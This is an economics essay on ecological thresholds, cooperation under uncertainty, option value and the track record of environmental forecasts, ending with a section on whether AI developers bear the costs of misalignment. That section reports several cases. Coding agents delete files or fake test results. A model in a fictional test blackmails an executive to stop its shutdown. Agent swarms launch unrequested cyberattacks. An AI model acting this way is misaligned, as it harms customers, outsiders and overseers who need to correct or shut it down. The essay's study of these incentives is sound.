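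### Looking for thresholds in ecosystems

If most ecosystems had thresholds at similar levels of pressure, regulators could keep the pressure below them and expect little harm. In 2020 a team of ecologists led from the University of Oldenburg tested whether data show such thresholds. They combined 36 meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of earlier studies), which together contained 4,601 measurements of how natural communities responded to pressures such as warming, fertiliser, fishing and loss of species.

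The researchers applied three tests to each of 36 meta-analyses. They first checked whether responses changed as the pressure increased, and found that they did in 23. They then looked for a jump in how widely the responses varied, which should occur at pressures where some ecosystems have crossed a threshold and others have not. Eight meta-analyses had a significant change in variation, but only three of these were consistent with a threshold on closer inspection. Finally, the researchers looked for two separate groups of responses, as expected if ecosystems flipped between two states, and found them in none of the meta-analyses.

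The ecologists concluded that damage usually grows gradually with pressure and varies greatly from case to case. Even the smallest pressures sometimes changed an ecosystem several-fold. A regulator who believes in a safe limit may therefore overlook serious harm below it.

These results are weaker evidence about any single ecosystem. If a hundred lakes each turn murky at a different nutrient level, the share of murky lakes rises smoothly as nutrients increase, even though every lake has a threshold. The third test could still detect two groups of lakes in data with very little noise, but the ecologists' own simulations showed that moderate noise hides them. The experiments also rarely lasted more than tens of generations of the organisms involved.

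Other researchers, most of them at the Stockholm Resilience Centre, made some of these points in a reply. They argued that observations and experiments have documented thresholds in many particular ecosystems, and that knowing a threshold might exist is useful even if nobody can locate it. *Special feature*, an overview of research using long-term ecological records, adds that sediments show several past ecosystem reorganisations that short experiments could have missed.

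Both sides agree that it is hard to predict where a particular threshold lies. Some ecosystems will probably change abruptly, but it is rash to assume that a given one will, or that it is safe until it does. For policy, this uncertainty may matter more than how common thresholds are, because people find it harder to cooperate when they don't know where the danger begins.

### Cooperating to avoid an unknown threshold

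In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg used a game about climate change to test how uncertainty affects cooperation. Groups usually avoided a catastrophe when they knew the threshold that would trigger it. Uncertainty about how much damage the catastrophe would do made little difference, but cooperation collapsed when groups didn't know exactly where the threshold lay.

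Each group had ten players, who could spend money on poker chips that stood for cuts in emissions. A player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Each chip bought earned every player in the group €0.05. If the group bought too few chips, every player lost €15. Players could first propose a group target and pledge their own contributions, but the pledges were not binding.

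In one version, everyone knew that the group needed 150 chips. There were only 100 cheap chips, so players had to buy some expensive ones. If the others had bought 149 chips, the last player could save €15 by spending €1.

In another version, the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 with equal probability. Above 100, one more chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer. The chip also pays the buyer €0.05. A player who cares only about average winnings will not pay €1 for a benefit of €0.20. But the chip is worth €2 to the ten players together, so the group loses when nobody buys it. Most of the benefit is an externality, as it is when one boat leaves fish for the others.

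In 2014 the same two researchers reported results for narrower ranges. The middle column of the table, calculated from the rules of the game, is for an expensive chip bought inside the uncertain range.

| Threshold | Value of one more €1 chip to its buyer | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 if it is the chip that reaches 150 | 80% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 40% |
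| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0% |

Cooperation failed completely in every version where the chip cost more than it was worth to its buyer. Better knowledge of the threshold did not help the groups until it was precise enough to make the chip worth buying. Each version had only ten groups, so the percentages are rough.

Warnings in real life usually arrive after people have spent years making decisions. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) tested this in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, with 240 people in groups of six. Each player had $40 and could pay up to $4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund ended below the threshold, players lost 90% of their remaining money.

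Groups that knew the threshold was $120 had a 90% chance of avoiding the loss, compared with 42% for groups told only that it lay between $0 and $240. Other groups started with the same wide range but received a warning halfway through that narrowed it. Narrowing the range to $84 to $156 did not help, and those groups had a 38% chance. The chance rose to 61% when the warning gave a range of $108 to $132, although there were too few groups to rule out luck.

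Even the groups with the precise warning took a large risk. They paid in about $124 on average, although $132 would have removed the risk and cost each player less than $2 more. Only a fifth of the groups paid that much. Hurlstone and colleagues also point out that the best way to find a threshold is to get closer to it, and by then it may be too late to stop.

The players were mostly young people at a university with a few dollars at stake, so we can infer little about governments from the exact percentages. In earlier experiments that Hurlstone and colleagues cite, players also cooperated more when the threshold was uncertain than when there was none. And governments have options the players lacked, such as punishing those who refuse to contribute. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions gave countries a reason to join whether or not anyone knew how much chlorine the stratosphere could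 take.

### When waiting to learn is worth the cost

A person deciding alone has no free riders to worry about but may still not know how much harm an action will do. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that under such uncertainty it can be better to delay an irreversible step, even if the step looks worthwhile on average.

Suppose a landowner can build on a wild site. Building immediately yields 10 now and 10 later, a total of 20. Left wild, the site yields nothing now and has a 0.4 probability of being worth 40 later, perhaps because a plant there proves useful. Otherwise it is worth nothing. Preserving it permanently is therefore worth 16 on average, so building looks better.

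But the landowner can also wait. If the site proves valuable, the owner keeps it and gets 40. If it doesn't, the owner builds then and still gets 10. Waiting therefore yields an average of 0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 10 = 22, which is more than building now yields, even though building now yields more than preserving the site for good.

The OECD describes this kind of option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Economists measure it in two ways, which Traeger (2014) explains in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*. The first is the value of learning if the site is preserved, which in the example is 6 (22 minus 16). The second is the net value of preserving the site when learning is possible, which is 2 (22 minus 20). The landowner should use the second to decide whether to wait, because it accounts for the income lost by not building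 now.

Waiting is the better choice here only because building is irreversible and the owner will learn something. Building now would be better if the owner would learn nothing new about the site, or could later restore it cheaply. Suppose restoration costs 20. The owner could build, collect 10, and then restore the site if it proved valuable. That plan is worth 10 + 0.4 × (40 − 20) + 0.6 × 10 = 24, which is more than waiting is worth. If restoration costs more than 25, waiting is better. Damage that can be undone only at a high enough cost can therefore justify as much caution as permanent damage.

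Waiting also gives up what the owner could earn by building now. If building yielded 13 now instead of 10, the owner would do better to build at once. Later economists found that the case for caution is less general when the choice is how much to build rather than whether to build.

### The reply that prevention is irreversible too

The OECD notes that the costs of a policy can be irreversible, as can the loss of the benefits it protects. A power company that installs equipment to clean its smoke cannot get its money back if the smoke turns out to be harmless. Irreversibility can therefore also be a reason to wait before regulating.

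Suppose a safety device costs 10 and has no resale value. There is a 50% chance that the hazard is real, in which case the device prevents 5 of damage now and 20 later. Buying it now gains 2.5 on average. Waiting until the owner knows whether the hazard is real gains 5 on average, because it saves an average of 5 in unnecessary spending and adds an average of only 2.5 in early damage.

That calculation assumes the device will still work later. If the hazard passes a threshold in the first period and nobody can stop it afterwards, the owner gains nothing by waiting and should buy the device now. The answer depends on which option is lost first, which is hard to know when the threshold is uncertain.

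The economist Charles Sims writes that sunk costs and inflexible politics often matter more in these calculations than irreversible environmental damage, which would favour weaker or later regulation. He re-examines that result for cases with a tipping point that people can still avoid. The result is less convincing there, because an unneeded device wastes at most its price, while the damage beyond a tipping point may be much larger. But a very expensive policy to avoid an unlikely tipping point could still be a mistake.

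People can sometimes choose a middle option between full prevention and doing nothing, such as spending a little on research or monitoring, which makes it easier to act later if the danger proves real. DuPont's search for CFC substitutes in the 1970s made a ban easier when the evidence came in, without committing anyone to one beforehand.

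## Whether forecasts of unpriced harm have a better record

Northern cod, the plains bison, overpumped aquifers and the ozone layer all suffered serious damage. These cases help explain why prices fail, but we can't infer from them how often warnings about unpriced harm come true. Suppose scientists issue 100 such warnings and disaster follows ten. A historian who starts from the ten disasters will find a correct warning before each one, and would have found the same pattern if disaster had followed ninety. To estimate the base rate, we have to start from the warnings, including forgotten ones.

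The answer also depends on what counts as a forecast coming true. Wild fish stocks can shrink without collapsing by the predicted date, and fish farms can let people eat more fish than ever. We therefore have to ask separately whether the indicator got worse, whether the predicted collapse happened, and whether people ended up worse off.

### The fifteen trends Simon refused to bet on

In 1990 Julian Simon won his bet with Paul Ehrlich because all five metals they had bet on had become cheaper after adjusting for inflation. In May 1995 he challenged environmentalists in the *San Francisco Chronicle* to bet on any trend in "material human welfare", according to The Scientist's *Notebook*. Simon made a bolder claim in the same newspaper that year, quoted in *The Simon-Ehrlich bet* (Collins, 2011), that every measure of material and environmental welfare had improved.

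Three days after the challenge, Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider offered to bet $1,000 on each of 15 trends they expected to get worse between 1994 and 2004. The table sorts the full list, taken from the website Econlib, by subject.

| Subject | What Ehrlich and Schneider predicted |
|---|---|
| Atmosphere | Higher temperatures; more carbon dioxide, nitrous oxide and low-level ozone; higher sulphur dioxide emissions in Asia |
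| Land and food | Less cropland, agricultural soil, and rice and wheat per person; less firewood per person in developing countries |
| Wild nature | Less virgin tropical forest, a smaller ocean catch per person, fewer species |
| Health and wealth | More deaths from AIDS, lower sperm counts and more reproductive disorders, a wider gap between the richest and poorest tenths |

Simon turned down all fifteen bets. He said it was as if he had predicted better performances at the next Olympics and his opponents wanted to bet on the weather or the state of the track.

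In *Care to Wager Again?*, Desrochers, Geloso and Szurmak (2021) examined Simon's reasons. He thought that government policy had caused or worsened some environmental problems, so these trends were a poor test of free markets. He also expected pollution to rise while a country industrialises and fall once its people are rich enough to demand cleaner surroundings, so a ten-year bet might cover only the rise. Above all, he wanted to bet on welfare itself, including life expectancy, death rates and food.

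Desrochers and colleagues then calculated that over the ten years the bet would have covered, Ehrlich and Schneider would have won on 11 trends and Simon on one, with three undecided. With more recent data, the score was nine to three in Ehrlich and Schneider's favor, again with three undecided. The economist Bryan Caplan reports both scores in *Truth Serum* (Bet On It).

Eleven out of fifteen is far better than Ehrlich's zero out of five on metals, but he and Schneider were almost certain to win some of these bets. Five of the trends were amounts per person, and the world's population grew by about 14% in the decade, so fertile cropland per person would fall unless cropland grew at least as fast. There is no official statistic for "fertile cropland", so Desrochers and colleagues gave Ehrlich and Schneider that point based on population growth alone.

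Carbon dioxide was also bound to rise unless the world quickly cut its emissions by about half. The temperature bet started low because the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo had cooled the planet for about two years. The trends overlap, since population growth pushed down all five per-person amounts and greenhouse gases helped raise temperatures. The score therefore rests on far fewer than fifteen independent tests.

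None of the fifteen predictions forecast collapse. Ehrlich had once predicted mass starvation, as Econlib (2008) points out, but with money at stake he offered to bet only on a decline in rice and wheat per person. Caplan concludes that betting makes people more careful. Ehrlich and his wife Anne thought bets were a poor way to settle disputes about the human future. Either way, success on mild predictions is little evidence for the alarming ones.

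Rice and wheat also show how an indicator can worsen while people do better. Garrett Schmitt, a reader of Econlib, calculated from FAO and US Census figures that yearly rice output per person fell from 96.5 to 93.2 kilograms, and wheat output per person from 100.1 to 93.6 kilograms. Yet the world's food supply in calories per person increased.

Deaths from AIDS rose as predicted until about 2004 and have since fallen by roughly 70% as treatment reached poorer countries. A bet on rising deaths that ended in 2004 would have won just before the decline began.

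Simon's preferred indicators were just as favourable to him. Life expectancy rose from 66.1 years in 1994 to 72.6 in 2018, and people ate more fish, counting farmed fish. Of these indicators, he would have lost only on skin cancer, which became slightly more common after adjusting for age. Desrochers and colleagues conclude that events largely bore out his optimism.

That is accurate about average human welfare so far, but it doesn't make the environmental warnings wrong. Medicine can lengthen lives while the atmosphere gets worse. Collins replies to Simon's Olympic comparison that athletes might do even better on a good track. Similarly, environmental damage may leave people with less than they would otherwise have had, even if they are richer than their parents.

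### Did the missing price make the difference?

The economist Vincent Geloso, one of the three researchers who scored the offer, argues that Simon's optimism was always conditional. In an article for AIER, a free-market research institute, Geloso writes that Simon thought markets would solve environmental problems only where governments secured property rights and did not distort prices. Geloso gives fuel subsidies as an example of such distortion, and cites estimates that ending them would cut the world's greenhouse gas emissions by 5% to 36%.

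Even by the highest of those estimates, most of the emissions would remain. If every missing property right counts as a government mistake, no unpriced harm could be evidence against Simon's theory. The condition makes his theory more accurate, but it also removes any reason to expect the success of metal markets to carry over to the air or the open sea.

Legal Planet's *Paul Ehrlich and The Bet*, published after Ehrlich's death in March 2026, draws the opposite lesson to Geloso's. Ehrlich told the writer, a friend of thirty years, that in 1980 he had not understood how strongly markets push commodity prices down. The article argues that his second list was about public goods, which have no price to give anyone a reason to find a solution.

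This describes the atmosphere and wild species well, but people buy and sell rice, wheat and firewood. Output of rice and wheat per person also fell, so the score does not show that the missing price made the difference.

The environmental writer Donella Meadows described two bets that ended in 1990 and make a neater comparison. Ehrlich took the pessimistic side of a bet about prices and lost to Simon. Within months of that result, the climate scientist James Hansen won $100 from a sceptic, Hugh Ellsaesser, with a pessimistic bet about an unpriced harm, because 1990 was the warmest year on record. Ellsaesser said Hansen had been lucky, and one warm year could not prove him wrong.

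### The end of seafood in 2048

In *Impacts of Biodiversity Loss on Ocean Ecosystem Services* (2006), Worm, Barbier and colleagues made one of the more alarming forecasts. They counted a species as collapsed when its yearly catch was below 10% of the highest on record, and 29% of fished species met that definition in 2003. Mongabay's *All stocks of wild seafood species to collapse by 2048* (2006) quotes lead researcher Boris Worm as saying that all fished species would collapse by 2048 if the long-term trend continued.

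The date came from extending a curve. The share of collapsed species had grown roughly with the square of the number of years since 1950. By 2048, 98 years would have passed, 1.85 times the 53 that had passed by 2003. The 2003 share of 29% would therefore be multiplied by 1.85 squared, or 3.42, and reach about 99%. With straight-line growth, it would reach only 54%. The curve fitted the past well, but that is a weak reason to extend it another 45 years, and it passes 100% soon after 2048.

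Steven Murawski and colleagues objected in *Biodiversity Loss in the Ocean* (2007) that the catch is a poor measure of how many fish there are. As in the later study of catch shares, a stock could count as collapsed just because a regulator was limiting the catch to let it rebuild. A species' record catch also can never fall, so a species whose catch merely fluctuates becomes more likely over time to drop below a tenth of its record.

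Worm then worked with Ray Hilborn, a fisheries scientist who had disputed such gloomy accounts. *Rebuilding Global Fisheries* (Worm, Hilborn and colleagues, 2009) used estimates of the fish in the water as well as catches. It redefined a collapsed stock as one below 10% of its unfished size, and 14% of the stocks with suitable assessments met that definition in 2007.

The share of collapsed stocks was still rising. Of 166 stocks, 63% were smaller than the size that gives the maximum sustainable yield, but fishing was light enough for nearly half of those to rebuild. Fishing pressure had fallen since the 1990s in five of the ten ecosystems studied most closely. In UC Santa Barbara's *Scientists Document Prospects for Recovery of Fisheries, Call for More Global Action*, Worm said the oceans "are not a lost cause".

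These results may give too optimistic a picture of fisheries worldwide. Most of the assessed stocks belonged to valuable, closely managed fisheries in rich countries, and the ten ecosystems supplied less than a quarter of the world's catch. Some of the boats that left those ecosystems moved to poorer countries with weaker controls.

The forecast for 2048 can't be checked yet, but the same curve implies that about 60% of species should have collapsed by 2026. The FAO's latest report classes 37.6% of assessed stocks as overfished, which is a much milder condition than collapse. The comparison is rough because the FAO measures stocks differently and cannot assess them all. Even so, the world's fisheries are in much better condition than the curve implied, although the share of sustainably fished stocks has continued to fall.

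### A million species by 2000

Around 1980, two biologists predicted large losses of species by the end of the century. In *The Sinking Ark* (1979), Norman Myers thought it quite likely that a million species would disappear in the century's last 25 years, an average of 40,000 a year. Thomas Lovejoy, in a chapter of the American government's *Global 2000 Report*, expected 15% to 20% of all species to be gone by 2000, mainly because people were clearing tropical forests.

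Simon and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky attacked both figures in 1984. The known rate in the twentieth century was about one extinction a year, and they argued that Myers had reached 40,000 by guessing. They also complained that Lovejoy had no data on how many species die out when people clear a given area of forest.

Ecologists usually estimate such losses from the fact that larger areas contain more species. In a common version of this method, the number of species grows with the fourth root of the area. Clearing half of a forest should eliminate 16% of its species, and clearing nine-tenths should eliminate 44%. But some species survive for decades in the remaining fragments. In 2011 Fangliang He and Stephen Hubbell showed that the method also overestimates the immediate losses, because a species dies out only when people have cleared the last place where it lives.

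Birds are a good test of the forecasts because people would notice if many of them disappeared. Scientists recognised about 9,000 bird species in 1980, so a 15% loss would have been about 1,350 species. About 20 are known to have died out in the last quarter of the twentieth century.

Other groups may have fared worse. A beetle that lives in a single valley is easier to wipe out than most birds, and scientists have never named most of the world's insects. Large losses could have gone unnoticed, but that possibility doesn't show that the forecasts were right. Simon and Wildavsky were right that the evidence did not support such high totals. Still, vertebrates are dying out many times faster than the natural rate, so extinction is not a minor problem.

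### Warnings that prevent the harm they predict

The early ozone forecasts are harder to score. By 1984 the US National Academy of Sciences had cut its forecast of the eventual ozone loss from about 16% to between 2% and 4%. The loss reached about 5% at its worst, in the early 1990s. But the Academy was forecasting the long-run effect of emissions that the Montreal Protocol went on to stop, so we don't know how large the loss would have been. Its forecasts also missed the much worse damage over Antarctica.

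A forecast of what will happen if people carry on as before is untested, rather than false, if they change course. This makes forecasting records hard to judge, because a successful warning can look like a false alarm afterwards. It also gives forecasters a convenient excuse, since anyone whose prediction fails can claim that the warning prevented the harm.

The claim that a warning prevented the disaster it predicted is believable if people acted after the warning, did enough to explain why the disaster didn't happen, and had independent evidence that the danger was real. The ozone warnings meet all three conditions. Scientists measured chlorine destroying ozone over Antarctica, and stratospheric chlorine began to fall after governments restricted the gases that supplied it.

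Fishing pressure in the five improving ecosystems had begun to fall in the 1990s, well before Worm published the forecast for 2048, so that forecast cannot have prompted the initial decline. Earlier warnings may have helped, but Worm, Hilborn and colleagues found that most rebuilding starts only after the evidence of overfishing is "drastic and undeniable". Among the regions they studied, only Alaska and New Zealand seemed to have acted sooner.

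Conservation has prevented some extinctions, but far too few to explain why the forecasts of Myers and Lovejoy were too high. In 2021 Friederike Bolam and colleagues estimated that it had saved between 28 and 48 species of birds and mammals since 1993. Even if all of them were birds that would otherwise have died out before 2000, adding them to the bird extinctions that did occur would leave the total more than a thousand short of Lovejoy's forecast.

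### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

A handful of famous forecasts is a poor sample, partly because startling predictions attract the most attention. For *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 supposed cases of needless health or environmental regulation, mostly from books and articles by critics of such rules, and checked each against later scientific reviews. The totals in the table come from their full list.

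| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| Scientists had not settled the question | 32 |
| People raised an alarm, but no regulation followed | 11 |
| The critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing one risk would have increased another | 6 |
| The regulation responded to a false alarm | 4 |

The four false alarms were the American swine flu vaccination campaign of 1976, warning labels on saccharin, restrictions on irradiated food, and extra maize planting in 1971 for fear of a crop disease. Ozone depletion and acid rain were on the critics' lists, but Hansen and Tickner classed both as real. They concluded that fear of false alarms is misplaced.

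The evidence does not support such a confident conclusion. Hansen and Tickner counted a false alarm only if a government had acted on it and scientists were later at least 67% sure there had been no danger. The false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, for instance, doesn't count because no government restricted the vaccine. They admit some of their verdicts are matters of judgement. Their 28 real risks include the food additive MSG, which most food regulators consider safe.

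The share of correct warnings therefore depends heavily on which cases are counted. It is 87.5% if we count only the 28 real risks and the four official false alarms. If the 11 unregulated alarms were also false, it falls to 65%. As a share of all 88 cases, the 28 real risks make up 32%.

Hansen and Tickner took their cases from critics' lists. These lists probably understate how often warnings are right, because critics had no reason to include warnings that everyone accepts, such as those about lead or smoking. But they also leave out alarms that faded before anyone wrote about them. The European Environment Agency, which published the study, had the opposite problem in an earlier volume, where every case was a correct warning that people had ignored. The volume's editors had asked industry for examples of needless precaution but received no suitable ones.

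Most of the 88 cases also concern food, medicines and chemicals, and a risk can be real without being catastrophic. The cases are therefore better evidence about whether feared hazards exist than about whether predicted disasters happen.

### What base rate the record supports

The table sets the four best-known forecasts against the questions from the beginning of this section.

| Forecast | Did the indicator worsen? | Did the predicted collapse happen? | Did people end up worse off? |
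|---|---|---|---|
| Fifteen trends, 1994 to 2004 | Mostly | The offer did not predict one | Not on average, but AIDS killed millions |
| Collapse of all fished species by 2048 | Yes | Not so far, and well behind the curve | Not on average, but some fishing towns did |
| Loss of 15% to 20% of species by 2000 | Yes | Not among birds | Not on average, as far as anyone can tell |
| Large worldwide loss of ozone | Yes | Untested, because governments acted | Perhaps slightly, through skin cancer |

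Forecasters of unpriced harm were usually right that things would get worse, a much better record than Ehrlich's on metal prices. This counts against the idea that the scarcity forecasts failed only because society produces too many alarms, since warnings about unpriced harms should then have been wrong about as often. But the forecasters seem to have been worse at judging how far a harmful trend would go, and Simon would have expected their exaggerated dates and totals.

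The three forecasts of collapse are far too few to show how often such forecasts come true. Counting all three as failures is too strict for the ozone forecasts and premature for the 2048 forecast. Even if 60% of such forecasts came true, three in a row would fail about 6% of the time.

The score also depends on which cases we choose. The biologists who warned in 1986 that Canada was overestimating its northern cod stock were right, and including them would make the score one success in four. But people remember their warning mainly because the cod collapsed.

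The record supports only a rough starting estimate. A warning that an unpriced harm is getting worse is more likely to be right than wrong, at least until somebody acts on it. A forecast that the harm will end in collapse by a particular date is much more doubtful, though not as certain to be wrong as the metals bet might suggest. Forecasts of an AI catastrophe resemble forecasts of collapse more than warnings of a worsening trend, so the good record of those warnings gives them little support.

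## Misaligned AI: who bears the cost and who can restrain it

Past forecasts leave the probability of an AI catastrophe very uncertain, so it matters a lot whether developers have good reason to prevent one. People used less copper because wasting it cost them money. AI developers would have a comparable incentive only if they would suffer much of the harm from a catastrophe, and if one developer's caution would reduce the danger even when others carried on.

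### Misalignment that customers notice

Much misalignment is bad for business. A company that pays for a coding agent wants it to do what the programmers ask. If the agent deletes files or fakes test results, some customers will switch to a competitor. Suppose an AI developer earns $50 billion a year and would lose 5% of that to such a fault. The loss would be $2.5 billion a year, so the developer would have a strong reason to fix the fault even if no regulator required it.

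Dario Amodei (2026), who runs the AI developer Anthropic, describes a similar reward for safety in the job market in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Those companies then usually become more interested in the practice. Amodei compares this to Adam Smith's invisible hand and says customers and the media sometimes exert the same pressure.

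Investors may not punish caution either. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after it announced on 30 November 2026 that it had delayed training its next model, according to a Reuters report relayed by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. But that was one morning's trading, and investors may have thought the delay would cost little.

These rewards could also protect people from dangers that customers never see. If the research that stops a model from faking test results also stops it from seizing control of a data centre, customers who pay for a more reliable model are already helping to pay for preventing a catastrophe. The case for relying on profit is strongest if everyday and catastrophic faults have the same causes.

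The economist Joshua Gans is optimistic for a different reason. He argues that a superintelligent AI would have little reason to kill people to protect its existence, because they would have little reason to threaten it. In his view, people are not slowing AI down, because it is too valuable to them. He worries more about malicious people using AI before it becomes superintelligent.

This argument is about the AI's incentives, not the developer's profits, and it covers only one motive. A system that sought more computing power for some other goal might harm people who posed no threat to it. People can also value AI in general and still shut down a particular system. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, describes an experiment with such a case in the Australian Treasury's *Address at Giblin Lecture, University of Tasmania* (2026). Anthropic gave a model the role of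 a company's email agent and let it discover that an executive planned to shut it down that day. The model threatened to reveal his affair unless he cancelled the shutdown, and most other leading models usually resorted to blackmail too. In this fictional scenario, the conflict arose even though the company had a use for the agent.

### A trillion-dollar risk that costs the firm a billion

Suppose a firm worth $1 trillion plans to release a system that has a 0.1% chance of causing $1,000 trillion of harm, or a little under ten years of world output. The expected cost to society is $1 trillion (0.1% of $1,000 trillion). The firm can lose no more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is $1 billion (0.1% of $1 trillion). The other 99.9% of the expected cost is an externality.

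A safety programme that costs $20 billion and halves this risk would save society $500 billion in expectation. It would save the firm only $500 million, so shareholders who care only about money will reject it. They would pay more to fix the coding agent, which costs them $2.5 billion a year, than to remove the whole risk of catastrophe.

A firm worth $1 trillion has the same financial reason to prevent a disaster that does $1 trillion of damage as one that does $1,000 trillion, because it can't lose more than it is worth. These figures are invented, but the problem arises whenever the possible harm exceeds the firm's value.

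Customers are unlikely to supply the missing incentive. A buyer who chooses a safer model over a more capable one gets only a tiny share of the protection. Buyers also can't easily tell whether a model has a rare or concealed fault, just as people who bought foam in the 1980s could not tell which gas the factory had used. A developer that responds only to complaints may leave such faults unfixed.

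Misalignment can also harm outsiders first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents launched cyberattacks that nobody had asked for and that were unrelated to their task. The incident is named after Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It did little economic damage, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

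Developers would also die in a catastrophe that killed everyone, so they have more than money at stake. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when deciding how much to spend on reducing small risks. At that rate, avoiding a 0.1% chance of death is worth $10,000 to each employee, or $50 million to a firm with 5,000 employees. That is still tiny compared with the $20 billion safety programme. Avoiding a 20% chance would be worth $2 million to each employee. But employees can't avoid the danger by stopping work if they expect a rival to build the same system.

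### How much prevention would be worth

In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) estimated how much people alive today should pay for prevention, even if they cared nothing for future generations. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of American output per person. How much of that to spend depends on how much the spending would reduce the risk.

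In Jones's model, a typical person divides income between consumption and prevention for a fixed period. At the end of it, AI either kills everyone or does not. If people spend x on prevention, the risk is

risk = (1 − φ) × δ₀ + φ × δ₀ × e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of it that spending can remove, and α determines how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. Jones's baseline assumes that a 1% risk arrives in ten years and that spending can remove half of it. In slides for a later talk, Jones wrote that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, cutting the risk from 1% to 0.75%.

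With these assumptions, the best plan is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. By the formula above, that lowers the risk only from 1% to about 0.67%. The spending is still worthwhile in the model because people value their remaining years much more than a little extra consumption now. The table shows what happens when one assumption changes.

| Assumption changed | Best yearly spending, as a share of GDP |
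|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9% |
| The danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% |
| People give some weight to future generations | 29.5% |

Nobody knows the right values, so Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges, such as 0% to 2% for the initial risk. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of the simulations. It was zero in 33.1% of them, generally because the risk was small or money did little to reduce it. In the baseline, it also falls to zero if the initial risk is only 0.1%.

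Gans reports a challenge to the value of life used in this calculation. The economist Judy Chevalier inferred a value of about $750,000 per life from what society spends to avoid asteroid impacts. At that value, optimal spending in Jones's baseline would be zero. But asteroid protection is also a public good, so government spending on it may understate how much people value their lives.

The effectiveness of spending is a bigger uncertainty, because nobody has measured how much a billion dollars of safety research reduces the risk. Gans thinks the only known way to reduce it is to slow AI down dramatically, and the main loss would then be delayed benefits. Jones still thinks spending about $100 billion, a third of 1% of American GDP, is easy to justify.

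The benefits of AI could be very large. In the same slides, Jones summarises earlier work on how great a one-time risk of extinction people should accept if AI would otherwise raise economic growth to 10% a year. The answer is 33% if each doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing, but 2% or less if extra income matters much less to people who are already rich. If AI also halved death rates, the answer in the second case would rise to about 25%, because people might otherwise die of a disease that AI could cure.

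A developer will receive only part of these benefits and bear only part of the harm, so in principle it could develop AI too slowly as well as too quickly. But Jones's calculations describe people who weigh their own gains against their own risk, whereas a developer exposes billions of people who have not agreed to the risk. Jones concludes that AI laboratories' actions have "huge externalities" and that the result without intervention is almost certainly inefficient.

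### Does AI development resemble an open fishery?

Unlike fish that belong to whoever catches them first, AI models already have owners, but their developers share the time people have to learn how to make powerful AI safe before somebody builds a dangerous system. Any developer that moves faster leaves everyone less of that time, and no developer can stop the others.

Few companies can afford to compete in developing the most advanced AI. Wachter and Wachter (2026) report in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the five largest American technology firms invested $380 billion in 2025, and that forecasts for 2026 were roughly double. They add that these firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. Newfoundland's fishing companies also borrowed heavily because they expected growth, and then could not afford a smaller catch.

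A developer that pauses alone can delay the first dangerous system by no more than its lead over its closest rival. If it is three months ahead and pauses for a year while the rival keeps the same pace, the system arrives three months later, and a less careful company may have built it. Anthropic has made a similar argument, in a statement that *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes from another newsletter. The company said that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing.

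Anthropic's own delay lasted at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. The company postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, mainly to improve the model's alignment and its protection against theft. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

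The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that this would gain a median of two to three days before dangerous capabilities arrive (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland suspects that the true figure is slightly higher. The effect could be this small even without rivals, because Anthropic delayed only one stage of its work and could make progress on its other research in the meantime.

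Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build better ones. Lifland estimates that if developers kept this up throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants the law to require would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These estimates are medians with wide uncertainty, but a repeated delay before new models are used to build better ones seems to gain more time than a longer one-off delay elsewhere.

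Concern about safety can keep a developer in the race. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, describes a developer who thinks the outcome has an 80% chance of being good if it wins, but only 60% if a rival does. That developer would expect stopping alone to make a good outcome less likely. If several companies each believe they are the most careful, they can all reason this way and continue.

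Restraint should work better in AI than in fishing in one respect. A leading developer that holds back a model gives its followers less to copy, whereas a crew that leaves fish in the water makes fishing easier for everyone else. Dearnaley thinks Chinese companies had started to fall behind because Anthropic and OpenAI made it harder to train new models on their models' outputs. If that is right, followers would slow down when the leaders did, and a pause could gain more time than the size of the lead suggests.

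### Liability, insurance and taxes

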